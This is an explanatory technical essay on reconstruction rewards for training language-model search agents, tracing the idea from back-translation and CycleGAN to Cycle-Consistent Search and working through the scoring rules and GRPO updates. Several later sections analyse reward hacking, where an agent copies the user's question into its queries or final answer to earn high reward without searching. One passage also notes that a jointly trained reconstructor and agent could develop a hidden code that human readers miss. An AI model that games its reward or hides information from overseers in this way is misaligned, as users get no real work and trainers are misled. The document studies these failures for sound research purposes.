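# Reconstruction-based rewards for language-model agents and the problem of leakage through copied words

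## What a reconstruction reward is and where the idea comes from

A reconstruction reward is a training score that measures how well a second model can recover an AI system's input from its output. Suppose the input is a user's question and the output is a record of searches. The second model predicts the question from the searches, and the score is higher when the prediction is closer to the real question. Computing this score doesn't require the correct answer to the question. Researchers in machine translation have trained systems this way since at least 2016. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that answer questions by searching.

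### Agents, rewards and answer keys

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses outside tools. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical loop for a search agent, whose tool is a search engine. The model writes some reasoning and then a search query between two special markers. Software outside the model detects the closing marker, runs the query and pastes the results into the text. The model then continues until it writes a final answer or reaches its limit on actions.

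Each query is an action, and the results that come back are an observation. The full record of one attempt is a trajectory. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) counts the model's intermediate reasoning as part of the trajectory, while An and colleagues list only the actions, the observations and the final response. The model being trained is the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given the question and everything that has happened so far.

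Reinforcement learning adjusts that rule by trial and error. The agent makes an attempt and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the choices behind high-reward attempts more likely. The hard part is deciding how to compute the reward. Jin and colleagues extract the agent's final answer and compare it with a known correct answer by exact string matching. Training signals that depend on known correct answers are called gold supervision.

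Supervised training of a search agent needs complete gold trajectories, with the right sub-queries, reasoning and retrieved text, which *SAGE* (2026) notes are expensive to collect. Reinforcement learning on final answers removes that need but still requires many question-answer pairs. An and colleagues argue that in specialised or fast-changing fields such pairs are often too expensive or unavailable, though they don't give a figure for the cost. Somebody has to work out each answer before the agent can train on the question, and a request for a long report on a broad topic has no single correct answer to match.

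Even when gold answers exist, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model searched well. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) examined 3,321 training questions that could not be answered from the available document collection. A model trained with Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once, and it answered 831 of those correctly on every attempt. The model probably guessed from memory. An algorithm that compares attempts at the same question learns nothing when all of them succeed. The other 866 questions, roughly a tenth of the training set, did produce a learning signal, but much of it may have rewarded lucky recall instead of good searching.

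### Recovering the question

An and colleagues replace the answer key with a cycle in which the agent turns the question into a trajectory and a separate model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the question from the trajectory alone. The reward is the similarity between the reconstructor's guess and the original question. They hypothesize that a good search losslessly encodes what the user wanted to know, so a competent reader should be able to decode it.

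In their example, a user wants the population of the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born. They give three trajectories. The last column of the table below adds the question that a reader who saw only the searches and results would probably guess.

| Trajectory | What the agent looked up and found | Likely guess |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The architect is Adrian Smith; Smith's birthplace is Chicago; Chicago has about 2.7 million people | What is the population of the architect's birthplace? |
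| Incomplete | The architect is Adrian Smith; Smith's birthplace is Chicago | Where was the architect born? |
| Off-target | The chief structural engineer is William F. Baker; Baker's birthplace is Fulton, Missouri; Fulton has about 12,000 people | What is the population of the structural engineer's birthplace? |

The complete trajectory should be the easiest to turn back into the user's question because it contains evidence of every part of it, including the building, the architect, the birthplace and the population. The incomplete trajectory has no evidence of the population. The off-target one takes the right kinds of steps but follows the wrong person. Each of these two would be a good search for some other question, so the fault only shows up when someone compares the guessed question with the one the user asked.

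The population figure itself has almost no effect on which question a reader guesses. If the search results had given Chicago's population as five million, the guess would have been the same. A high reconstruction reward is therefore better evidence that the search addressed the question than that the answer is true.

### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory gives the intuition a unit. The entropy of the question, written H(Q), is the uncertainty about which question the user asked before anyone has read the trajectory. When the candidates are equally likely, entropy is the number of yes-or-no answers it takes to single one out. Eight candidates take three answers, since each answer halves the field, so the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. (The general formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each candidate, and it gives a lower figure when some candidates are likelier than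 others.)

Suppose the eight candidates come from three either-or choices. The building is the Burj Khalifa or the Shanghai Tower. The person is the architect or the structural engineer. The user wants either the name of that person's birthplace or its population.

Conditional entropy, H(Q | T), is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after reading the trajectory T. Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

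I(Q; T) = H(Q) − H(Q | T)

An agent that always stops as soon as it has found a birthplace runs the same searches for the birthplace question and the population question. Its trajectories reveal the building and the person, but not which of these two questions the user asked. Two candidates remain, so the conditional entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. An agent that looks up the population exactly when the user wants it leaves no uncertainty, so its trajectories carry the full 3 bits.

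An and colleagues derive their training objective from this mutual information. The entropy of the questions depends only on the training set, so the agent can raise the mutual information only by lowering the conditional entropy. This means raising the average log-probability of the original question given the trajectory. Nobody can compute that probability exactly, so An and colleagues estimate it with a fixed, pre-trained language model.

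The substitution matters because it lets the reward penalize consistent mistakes that leave mutual information unchanged. An agent might always confuse the two jobs, searching for the engineer when the user wants the architect and vice versa. Its mutual information would still be 3 bits, because a reader who knew about the swap could undo it. A fixed reconstructor that takes words in their ordinary sense would guess the wrong question, and the reward would drop, as it should.

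Translation systems can lose information much as the agent that stops too early does. In *Lost in Machine Translation*, Cohn-Gordon and Goodman (2019) point out that two leading systems gave the same French sentence for "I cut my finger" and "I cut my finger off", so a reader of the French can't tell whether the finger was severed. They modified an English-to-German translator to favour translations from which a reverse model could recover the English. For the evaluation, they used a separate system, Google Translate, to translate the German back into English, because a translator with access to its own grader might improve the round trip without producing meaningful German. Recovery of the English improved from 43.35 to 47.34 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many word sequences a text shares with a reference. The German also improved, from 37.42 to 38.29 against reference translations.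 The gain in translation quality is small and comes from 750 sentences, but it suggests that keeping the input recoverable and doing the task well can go together.

### From translation to agents

People have long checked translations by translating them back into the original language. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) traces the practice to human translators, including Mark Twain, who used it for comic effect, and notes that visual tracking has relied on a similar forward-and-backward check for decades.

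Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, turned the habit into a reinforcement learning reward. One model translates an English sentence into French, and another translates the French back. The reward for the French version is the log-probability that the backward model gives to the original English sentence, plus a lightly weighted bonus from a French language model for natural wording. The same procedure runs in the other direction, and both translators improve. Xia and colleagues first trained the translators on a tenth of a collection of 12 million English-French sentence pairs. After dual learning, the French-to-English system scored 27.50 on BLEU, against 22.27 for a conventional system trained on the same tenth and 27.49 for one trained on the whole collection. The English-to-French system closed much of the gap but not all of it, scoring 28.73 against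 29.92 for a conventional system trained on the whole collection. The reconstruction reward could thus replace much of the paired training data for translators that had already learned from some.

A year later, in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) trained a translation system without any paired sentences. The system started with a crude word-by-word dictionary, also learned without paired text. It then trained on rebuilding sentences from corrupted copies and from its own rough translations, which improved with each round. On a standard English–French benchmark, it matched a supervised system trained on 100,000 sentence pairs but fell well short of the best supervised systems of the day.

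Zhu and colleagues applied the principle to images in CycleGAN. They had photographs of horses and photographs of zebras, but no pairs showing what a given horse should look like as a zebra. They trained one network, G, to turn horses into zebras and another, F, to turn zebras into horses, and penalised any difference between a horse picture x and F(G(x)), the result of converting it to a zebra and back. A second penalty, from a network trained to tell real pictures from generated ones, pushed G(x) to look like a real zebra. They found that good results needed both penalties.

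By then, agent researchers were also working backwards from actions to instructions, often for a different purpose, such as producing training data. In *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018) trained a "speaker" model to describe routes through photographed buildings. It then wrote directions for new routes, which became extra training data for agents that follow written directions. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *OS-Genesis* for agents that operate phone and web interfaces. Their software clicks through an interface without a set task and saves the screen before and after each action. A language model then infers what instruction each step could have served and builds larger tasks from those instructions. On AndroidWorld, a test of everyday phone tasks, the resulting data raised one model's success rate to 17.41%,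 compared with 9.82% for the best alternative way of generating data.

A reconstruction reward starts from an instruction that somebody gave and scores the agent on whether that instruction is recovered from its behaviour. OS-Genesis also infers instructions from behaviour, but it does not use a reconstruction reward. Its software starts clicking without an instruction, so there is no original to compare the inferred instruction with, and the inferred instruction becomes a new training example. Sun and colleagues do score the trajectories they later collect for these tasks, but on whether the agent completed the task and acted coherently.

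Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, had already built a reward of this sort for the building-navigation task. Their "cycle-reconstruction reward" is the probability that a critic model, reading the agent's route, would produce the directions the agent had received. The method still needed gold supervision, because the critic learned from human demonstrations and the agent also earned a reward for getting closer to the true destination. Without the reconstruction reward, success in unfamiliar buildings fell only modestly, from 42.5% to 40.6%. In one run they show, the agent followed most of its directions but failed to recognise the laundry room where it should have stopped, and ended 5.5 metres away. That run earned a reconstruction reward of 0.54, about the same as the 0.53 for a fully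 successful run on other directions.

*Iron* (Ying, Bu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two uses in an agent that operates screens. At each step the agent considers several possible actions. For each one, it infers what goal its actions so far would serve if it took that action next, and scores how well that goal matches the user's instruction. The scores guide the search for a good sequence of actions and help select trajectories for training. The system relabels failed attempts with the goals they appear to have served, and keeps those that pass a quality filter as training examples. *Iron* still begins with expert demonstrations, whereas An and colleagues' reward needs only the questions and a general-purpose reconstructor.

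They argue that a trajectory with the evidence needed to resolve the question should allow a reader to infer the question. Training relies on the converse, that a recoverable question indicates a good search, which does not follow. Xia and colleagues had some protection against copying because their language model rewarded natural French, as did Zhu and colleagues because their network penalised unrealistic zebras. Search queries are usually in the same language as the question, so this protection is missing. Lample and colleagues had the same problem when their model rebuilt sentences within one language. It quickly learned to copy the input word by word, so they had to corrupt the input to prevent this.

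Copying a question into a search query also makes the question recoverable. An agent can therefore earn a high reconstruction reward by repeating the user's words, even if its searches find nothing useful.

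## Building the reward: the reconstructor, the score and the training update

How easily an agent can exploit a reconstruction reward depends on the model that reads the trajectory, the rule that scores its guess, and the algorithm that uses the scores to update the policy. An and colleagues start from a mathematical objective, but some of their practical choices depart from it.

### The objective and its lower bound

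The objective is to maximise the mutual information between question and trajectory, which means lowering the conditional entropy H(Q | T). Written out,

H(Q | T) = −E[log p(Q | T)]

Here p(Q | T) is the true probability of the question given the trajectory, and E is the average over questions and the trajectories the agent produces for them. Because of the minus sign, a lower entropy means a higher average log-probability.

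The true probability is out of reach because it depends on how likely the agent was to produce the same trajectory for every other question that someone might have asked. In 2003 Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, showed how to work with an approximation. They were studying noisy communication channels, but their result covers any model q that reads a trajectory and assigns probabilities to questions:

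I(Q; T) ≥ H(Q) + E[log q(Q | T)]

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) gives a short proof. On average, no model can give the real questions a higher log-probability than the true distribution does, so replacing p with q either lowers the right-hand side or leaves it unchanged. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) notes that the gap is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The gap is zero only when q matches the true probabilities.

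In a reconstruction reward, q is the reconstructor. Because H(Q) is constant, the agent raises the bound by raising the log-probability that the reconstructor assigns to the original question. Barber and Agakov also show that this raises a lower bound on the probability of a correct reconstruction, so the objective matches the everyday idea of guessing the question.

The eight equally likely questions about the two towers have an entropy of 3 bits. If an agent's searches always identify the question and the reconstructor gives the right one a probability of 0.8, the bound is 3 + log₂ 0.8, or about 2.68 bits, slightly below the true value of 3 bits. For the agent that always confuses the architect with the engineer, the reconstructor might give the right question a probability of only 0.05, which would lower the bound to 3 + log₂ 0.05, or about −1.32 bits.

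Mutual information is never negative, so −1.32 is useless as an estimate, but as a reward it correctly penalises the mix-up. Barber and Agakov also got a few negative values in their experiments on mobile-phone signals and left them off the plot.

### Choosing the reconstructor

Barber and Agakov's algorithm alternates between adjusting the encoder with the decoder fixed and adjusting the decoder with the encoder fixed. An and colleagues keep only the first step, training the agent while the reconstructor stays frozen.

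Training the reconstructor too would tighten the bound, since it would learn to interpret the agent's trajectories more accurately. But it would also learn the agent's mistakes. After enough examples from the confused agent, it would learn to infer a question about the architect from a search for the engineer. The reward would rise back towards its maximum while users kept getting facts about the wrong person. The two models might even develop a hidden code, which the reconstructor could use but a human reader would miss. A frozen reconstructor can't learn such a code, although the agent may still find, by chance, odd wording that the reconstructor can decode.

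If the reconstructor keeps changing, the same attempt can also get different scores at different times. A higher score may then come from a better agent or from a changed reconstructor, and the training algorithm can't separate the two. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze their reconstructor for this reason in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*.

Some tasks leave little choice but to train the reconstructor. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) study a pair of models. One describes a language model's internal state in words, and the other, the reconstructor, predicts that state from the description. General-purpose models don't output another model's internal numbers, so the reconstructor needs its own training. After initial supervised training, both models learn from the same batches. Lek and colleagues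 acknowledge that the reconstructor's predictions shift as the describing model learns, which makes the reward harder to stabilise.

Designers also have to decide whether to use a separate model as the reconstructor. An and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, when training much smaller open models. Gemini doesn't share the policy's weights, so it is less likely to misinterpret things in the same way. They list the need for an extra model as a limitation but consider it a small addition to the rest of the training.

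A strong reconstructor can also fill in missing facts from its training. Given the name Adrian Smith, Gemini might supply the Burj Khalifa even if the search results never mention the building. An and colleagues try to prevent this with a prompt that instructs Gemini to take every fact in the reconstructed question from the search results, keep all the constraints, and produce a question that justifies every step of the search. Gemini must reply "N/A" if the evidence is missing, contradictory or compatible with several questions.

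This makes Gemini partly a judge of the search. When the evidence is thin, a model that estimated probabilities would still spread them over the possible questions, whereas Gemini has to answer "N/A". The reward therefore depends on how faithfully Gemini follows the prompt, which the theory of the bound doesn't cover. An and colleagues don't describe a special score for "N/A", so the scoring model presumably compares the user's question with that string.

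Kong and colleagues use a copy of the policy instead. They work with chemical language models that can, for example, describe a molecule in words and produce a molecule from a description. They start with two identical copies, train one on the forward task and freeze the other as the reconstructor. After a full pass through the data, the roles swap. The improved model becomes the frozen reconstructor, and training moves to the reverse task. They ran four such rounds and stopped when the gains shrank. The reward stays fixed within each round, while the reconstructor improves between rounds.

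Using a copy of the policy as the reconstructor avoids the need to find a stronger model, but the starting model must already be reasonably good in both directions. The copy also has the same weaknesses as the policy. If the policy misuses a chemical term, the copy may well interpret the term the same way, so the misuse would be rewarded.

*Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) uses one model to translate English into a language such as Wolof and then translate the output back. Because both directions share the same weights, they can improve together, but the reconstructor also changes with every update and shares the translator's errors.

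Freezing a reconstructor can require more than fixing its weights. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) examines image generators that score their own pictures, and compares a frozen scorer with one that shares the generator's updates. The experimenters also froze the components that feed the frozen scorer and computed one of its inputs in advance from the untrained model, because training could otherwise have changed what the scorer received even though the scorer itself stayed the same.

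### Scoring the guess

The bound requires the log-probability of the original input, but many systems instead score the similarity between the original and a guess written by the reconstructor. In the table, x is the original input, x̂ is the guess, and T is the trajectory or other output that the reconstructor reads.

| Score | Formula | Cost for each attempt | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | (1/L) Σ log q(xᵢ, given T and the earlier tokens of x), where L is the length of x | One pass through the reconstructor, with no text to generate | Sensitive to exact wording; one surprising word can dominate |
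| Embedding cosine | E(x) · E(x̂) / (‖E(x)‖ ‖E(x̂)‖), where E turns a sentence into a vector | Generating a guess, then embedding it | High scores for near misses on the same topic |
| Word overlap | Distinct words of x that appear in x̂, divided by all distinct words of x | Generating a guess; the comparison is almost free | Low scores for paraphrases; ignores word order |
| Character overlap (chrF++) | (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), where P and R are precision and recall over short runs of characters | Same as word overlap | Also low for paraphrases, but gentler on different word endings |
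| Exact or functional equivalence | 1 if x̂ matches x or behaves identically, otherwise 0 | Generating a guess, and sometimes running a tool or test | No credit for a near miss |

**Log-likelihood.** Kong and colleagues sum the log-likelihood of each token (a word or part of a word) in the original input and divide by the input's length, so that long inputs don't get lower scores just for being long. They avoided sampled guesses partly because the usual text measures work poorly for chemistry, where similar strings can describe different molecules. The other reason was computing time. In a matched comparison, their method trained in 5 hours 37 minutes, against 9 hours 14 minutes for RTMol, a similar method that generates a full reconstruction each time.

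Because the score averages log-probabilities, one very unlikely token can lower it sharply. If the reconstructor gives three tokens of a four-token input a probability of 0.9 and the last 0.01, the average log-likelihood (using natural logarithms) is about −1.23. A reconstructor that gives every token 0.5 scores −0.69, which is better. This may be the right ranking if the unlikely token is "population" and the agent never looked up a population, but it is less helpful if the token is just an unusual choice of word.

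A log-likelihood has no lower bound, so it can swamp other parts of a reward. Kong and colleagues add a bonus for output in a valid chemical format and set its size from the lowest log-likelihood they see early in training. The bonus is meant to stop badly formatted answers from outscoring well-formed ones. They also warn that when many answers would be correct, a likelihood reward favours those that are easiest for the reconstructor to invert. With a narrow set of inputs, the policy can settle on a few "safe" molecules.

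Word overlap can score a wrong guess above a correct one. Suppose the user asks, "What is the population of the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born?", which has 12 distinct words. A guess that only replaces "architect" with "engineer" is about a different person, but it contains 11 of the 12 words and scores 0.92. The guess "How many people live in the birthplace of the architect behind the Burj Khalifa?" means the same as the original but contains only five of the 12 words, so it scores 0.42.

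Embeddings are supposed to fix this by giving sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. The paraphrase should then score highly, but the engineer question may too, since it shares its topic and structure with the original.

In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards on one task. They trained a model to reproduce the rest of a text from its opening, expecting texts from its training data to be easier to recover. On a scale where 50 is chance, their detector scored 81.3 with word-based rewards, 78.8 when a language model judged the similarity, 76.9 with embeddings and 74.8 without this training. Yin and colleagues think the model-based rewards were easier to game. Their task also suits word overlap unusually well, because the goal was to recover the original text, not a paraphrase.

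Attia and Fikri found that the choice of overlap score also matters. Across six combinations of model and language, training with chrF++ improved translations by an average of 2.47 chrF++ points, while training with BLEU improved them by 1.60. Measuring the improvement in chrF++ may favour training with chrF++, but the gap was widest in languages where word matches are rare, such as Wolof and Central Aymara.

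Attia and Fikri got much worse results with a learned score. When they rewarded reconstructions with BLEURT, a neural network that rates text similarity, the model soon produced outputs that BLEURT rated highly while the translations deteriorated. Embedding similarity is also a learned score, so An and colleagues' reward could have the same weakness. Their setup offers some protection because the agent can only influence what a frozen Gemini writes, whereas Attia and Fikri's model wrote the reconstruction itself and could tailor it to BLEURT.

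A language model can also act as a judge and score the reconstruction. *Recon* (2026) uses reconstruction to train models that predict what users will do. A judge rates how well the reconstructed action agrees with the real one, and a second call to the judge penalises reasoning that states the action outright. A judge can take account of meaning, but each call takes time and the judge can be fooled.

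Exact checks, where they exist, are the hardest to fool. In their evaluations, Kong and colleagues convert each molecule to a standard text form before comparing, because the same molecule can be written in many valid ways. For code, a trainer can run tests on the reconstructed program. Questions in ordinary language have no standard form and no tests to run, so a reward for search agents has to rely on a less exact comparison.

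### From likelihood to cosine similarity

An and colleagues derive a log-likelihood objective but train on embedding similarity instead. For each trajectory, Gemini writes one reconstructed question, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of that question and the original. They don't explain the switch. One possible reason is that log-likelihoods require a reconstructor that can return the probability of a supplied text, which many commercial services don't offer.

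The switch means the reward is no longer a lower bound on mutual information. A higher average cosine may still go with more information about the question, but Barber and Agakov's proof doesn't guarantee it.

It also changes which trajectories score best. Suppose that, given trajectory A, the reconstructor assigns 50% probability to the right question and 50% to one with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to it. Given trajectory B, it assigns 90% to the right question and 10% to an unrelated guess with a similarity of 0.30. A has the higher average cosine reward, 0.975 against 0.93, but B has the higher log-likelihood, because log 0.9 is well above log 0.5. Ranking A first is sensible if the 0.95 question is a paraphrase, but if it is the question about the engineer, the cosine reward favours a search that left the user's main point unsettled.

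Sampling the reconstructor's guess adds noise to the reward. Given trajectory B, the reconstructor might write the right question in one sample and the unrelated one in the next, so the same search would get a reward of 1.00 the first time and 0.30 the second. The log-likelihood would be identical both times. Averaging several guesses would reduce the noise, but each extra guess requires another generation.

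Lek and colleagues identify a subtler loss of information. Suppose an arrow of length one is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description reveals that it points either east or west. The description halves the options, which provides one bit of information, but the best single guess is no closer to the truth on average. If the guess is also an arrow of length one, the expected squared distance between the two is 2 with or without the description. The squared distance between two such arrows equals 2 minus twice their cosine, so the expected cosine reward doesn't change either. A log-likelihood would rise, because the probability of the true direction goes from a quarter to a half.

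Lek and colleagues respond by training a reconstructor that models the whole range of possible states and by rewarding descriptions with a bound on likelihood. An and colleagues' reward is unlikely to miss a full bit of information in this way, because questions about related topics rarely have opposite embeddings. But it can still undervalue a search that rules out some questions without bringing the average guess closer to the right one.

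### The settings for Cycle-Consistent Search

An and colleagues trained three Qwen models, with roughly 4, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on questions from two public datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For each question, the agent makes five attempts, each with at most four actions, and the search engine returns up to ten snippets. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reads the trajectory, with the final response removed and names in the queries masked, and writes its guess. Qwen3-Embedding-4B converts text into the embedding vectors used for the cosine score.

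Training lasts 300 steps with a batch size of 512, on 32 H100 GPUs. The batch size probably counts questions, since 512 isn't divisible by five. If so, each step needs 2,560 reconstructions and a full run needs 768,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the agents' answers in the final evaluation by comparing them with known correct answers. This makes a bias towards agents trained on its reconstructions less likely, but an independent grader would have been better.

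### From five rewards to an update

Five attempts at one question produce five rewards. An and colleagues use these to train the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others from the same prompt, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains another network to predict the reward and reinforces attempts that score above the prediction. GRPO doesn't need this network, which saves a good deal of memory because the network is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

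The result of the comparison is called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take five invented rewards of 0.95, 0.93, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. Their mean is 0.706 and their standard deviation is about 0.194.

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.244 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.224 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.106 | −0.55 |
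| 4 | 0.55 | −0.156 | −0.81 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.206 | −1.06 |

GRPO makes the choices in attempts 1 and 2 more likely and those in the other three less likely. Attempt 3 might be a decent search, but GRPO still penalizes it because two others scored higher. The subtraction also removes anything that affects all five scores equally, so the advantages don't change if a question's peculiar wording lowers every score by the same amount.

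Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how far apart the rewards are. Rewards of 0.730, 0.728, 0.695, 0.690 and 0.685 have gaps one-tenth the size of the earlier ones, yet they produce the same five advantages. When the attempts are almost equally good, small incidental differences in sampling and embedding can therefore cause a full-sized update. *Output-Space Search* (2026), which combines several rewards, omits the division to preserve their relative sizes, following a variant called Dr. GRPO. If all the rewards are identical, the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the group, but this is rare because cosine similarities almost always differ slightly.

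The algorithm then limits how far one batch can move the policy. It divides an attempt's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that produced it, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. An and colleagues clip the ratio to within 0.2 of 1, so the policy gains nothing further by making attempt 1 more than 1.2 times as likely as before, or attempt 5 less than 0.8 times as likely. A small penalty based on KL divergence also discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model, usually the model before training.

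Search results are part of the trajectory, but the agent didn't write them. *CriticSearch* (2025) describes the standard remedy: exclude retrieved text from the update and train only on the agent's own reasoning, queries and answer. An and colleagues likewise count only what the agent generated. All of that text gets the same advantage, including the final response, which Gemini never reads. In attempt 1, a useful query, a wasted query and a wrong answer would each get an advantage of 1.26. The update doesn't account for why the question was easy to guess, so the agent will do more of whatever it did in attempts 1 and 2.

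## How copying the input earns the reward without doing the task

Suppose attempts 1 and 2, which earned 0.95 and 0.93, had pasted the user's question into the search box and found nothing useful. Attempt 3 found the architect and the architect's birthplace but not the population, and earned 0.60. We would expect these rewards if the reconstructor can read the full queries, because for attempts 1 and 2 it only has to repeat the question it sees. GRPO then makes pasting more likely and real searching less likely.

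Copying the input is a form of reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes as raising the measured reward while doing worse at what the designers wanted. Other kinds of reward have the same weakness. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which catalogues flaws in the environments used to train agents, lists cases where "echoing the input earns much of the score". A reconstruction reward is especially vulnerable because the input is also what the reconstructor has to produce.

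### Leakage in bits

Leakage is information about the input that reaches the reconstructor even though the agent hasn't done the task. One way to measure it for a search agent is to imagine that the search engine returns only blank pages. Anything the trajectory still reveals about the question is leakage, because the agent has found nothing.

The eight equally likely questions about the two towers have an entropy of 3 bits. An agent that works step by step might first search for "Who is the architect of the Burj Khalifa?", which reveals the building and the person, or 2 bits. If the search returns a blank page, the agent has no name to look up next and stops. If the search engine works, the agent finds Adrian Smith and then Chicago, and whether it goes on to look up the population reveals the third bit, because it does so only when the user wants it. An agent that copies the question reveals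 all 3 bits whether or not the search engine works, so real searching adds 1 bit for the step-by-step agent and nothing for the copying agent.

The chain rule of information theory shows why the search results stop mattering. With A for the actions and O for the observations,

I(Q; A, O) = I(Q; A) + I(Q; O | A)

The first term on the right is what the actions alone reveal about the question. The second is what the observations add for a reader who has already seen the actions. Together they can't exceed H(Q), which is 3 bits here. If the first query repeats the question, the actions leave no uncertainty, so H(Q | A) = 0 and

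I(Q; A) = H(Q) − H(Q | A) = 3 − 0 = 3 bits

I(Q; O | A) = H(Q | A) − H(Q | A, O) = 0 − 0 = 0 bits

The ideal reward is already at its maximum, and no search result can change it. Pages about Adrian Smith, pages about the wrong person and blank pages all earn the same reward.

However, a second term of zero doesn't prove that the agent copied. In An and colleagues' example of a complete search, the three queries together contain 11 of the 12 distinct words in the user's question. A reader who saw only the queries could probably guess the question, so the observations would add little here too. But unless the agent already knew the facts, it needed the results to write the later queries. It couldn't ask about Chicago before finding out where Smith was born. In a genuine search, the results therefore affect the reward through the later queries. If the agent copies the question instead, the results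 lose this influence as well.

*BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a different task. A model reads a passage and reasons about what the next word might be, and a frozen scorer predicts the actual next word from the reasoning alone. If an ideal scorer could also read the passage, it would give every piece of reasoning the same reward, and the average update to the reasoning would be zero. This is because making one piece of reasoning more likely makes others less likely, and these changes cancel out when the rewards are equal. Similarly, once an agent has copied the question, everything it does afterwards earns the same reward, so the average update to those later actions is zero. In *BOW*, the reasoning can safely repeat parts of the passage because the scorer has to predict a word that the model never saw, but a reconstructor has to produce the question itself,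 so repeating the question gives the answer away.

These results hold for an ideal reader with access to the true probabilities. Gemini might instead follow its prompt and reply "N/A" to a copied question that yielded nothing useful.

### How the question reaches the reconstructor

The agent can earn the reward most directly by repeating the question as its query. It types "What is the population of the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born?" and the reconstructor copies the question from the query. Agents need little training to discover this. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to a research search service between June and December 2025. In fact-finding sessions, the agents tended to write out full questions with all their conditions, whereas earlier studies found that people use fewer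 and shorter queries.

The final response can also repeat the question. An agent could skip the search and reply, "The city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born has a population of about five million." The figure is wrong, but the sentence contains everything needed to reconstruct the question. Agents that do the search often restate the question too, because it makes the answer easier to read. An and colleagues treat the final response as the last action, so this information belongs to the first term in the chain rule.

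Hiding names leaves much of the question visible. If software replaces the building's name with a location tag, the copied query becomes "What is the population of the city where the architect of the [LOC] was born?" Ten of the 12 distinct words remain, as do 2 of the 3 bits, because the query still shows which person the question is about and what the user wants to know. Numbers can be just as revealing. In one of An and colleagues' examples, the masked query hides the name of a piece of music but keeps "pianist" and "1954". In another, it keeps a city's population of 225,000.

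The search results might supply the missing names. Masking changes what the reconstructor reads, but the search engine still receives the original query and tends to return pages that contain its words. Suppose the copied query brings back a page about the height of the Burj Khalifa. The reconstructor can replace the tag with the name from the page and recover the whole question, although the agent hasn't even found the architect. The page supplies the 1 bit that masking removed, and the ordinary words in the query supply the other 2.

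For this to inflate the reward, the search engine would have to return pages that repeat the name but lack the evidence. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found this tendency in dense retrievers, search models that turn queries and documents into vectors and look for close matches. For each of 250 questions, they wrote two documents. One repeated the name in the question and added a sentence about it that didn't contain the answer. The other contained the answer among eight unrelated sentences. The best of the eight retrievers in the main comparison ranked the document with the answer higher only 8% of the time, and the worst only 0.4%. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) also treats a preference for exact word matches as a known bias of dense retrievers.

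The documents in this test were designed to trigger several biases at once, and few real web pages are so lopsided. Most of the retrievers favoured the document containing the answer when the answer was near the start and the rest of the text was comparable. An and colleagues' agents also receive up to ten snippets for each query, so one empty page is less likely to displace the evidence.

The reconstructor would also have to accept the echoed name as evidence, which Gemini is instructed not to do. One of An and colleagues' examples earns a low reward, but it doesn't show that Gemini follows this instruction. The user asks, "Which pianist born in 1954 composed Wenji?" The agent copies the question and gets a page about Liu Wenjin, a composer born in 1937. The page never names the piece, so there was no echo for Gemini to reject. A better test would use results that mention *Wenji* without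 saying who wrote it. An and colleagues don't report how often such cases occur or how Gemini handles them, so the echo is a plausible source of leakage, but its size is unknown. The leakage also depends on the ordinary words left in the query, because a page about the Burj Khalifa can't by itself show that the user wanted to know the architect's birthplace.

### Harmless copying

A good search has to share some words with the question. "Who is the architect of the Burj Khalifa?" is a sensible first query, and it contains 6 of the question's 12 distinct words. A reward that penalised every shared word would discourage the agent from naming the building it needs to look up.

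A good search can begin with a complete copy of the question. One of An and colleagues' examples asks, "Which scientist lived longer, George Adomian or Edward Keonjian?" The agent's first query repeats the question, apart from a misspelling of "George", and returns Keonjian's dates, 1909 to 1999. The agent then looks up Adomian, who lived from 1922 to 1996. That is enough to answer the question, and the attempt earns a high reward. The agent with the question about *Wenji* also began with a copy, but its search stopped at the wrong composer. The two first queries look equally bad if one only counts shared words, although the agent comparing the scientists went on to find the evidence it needed.

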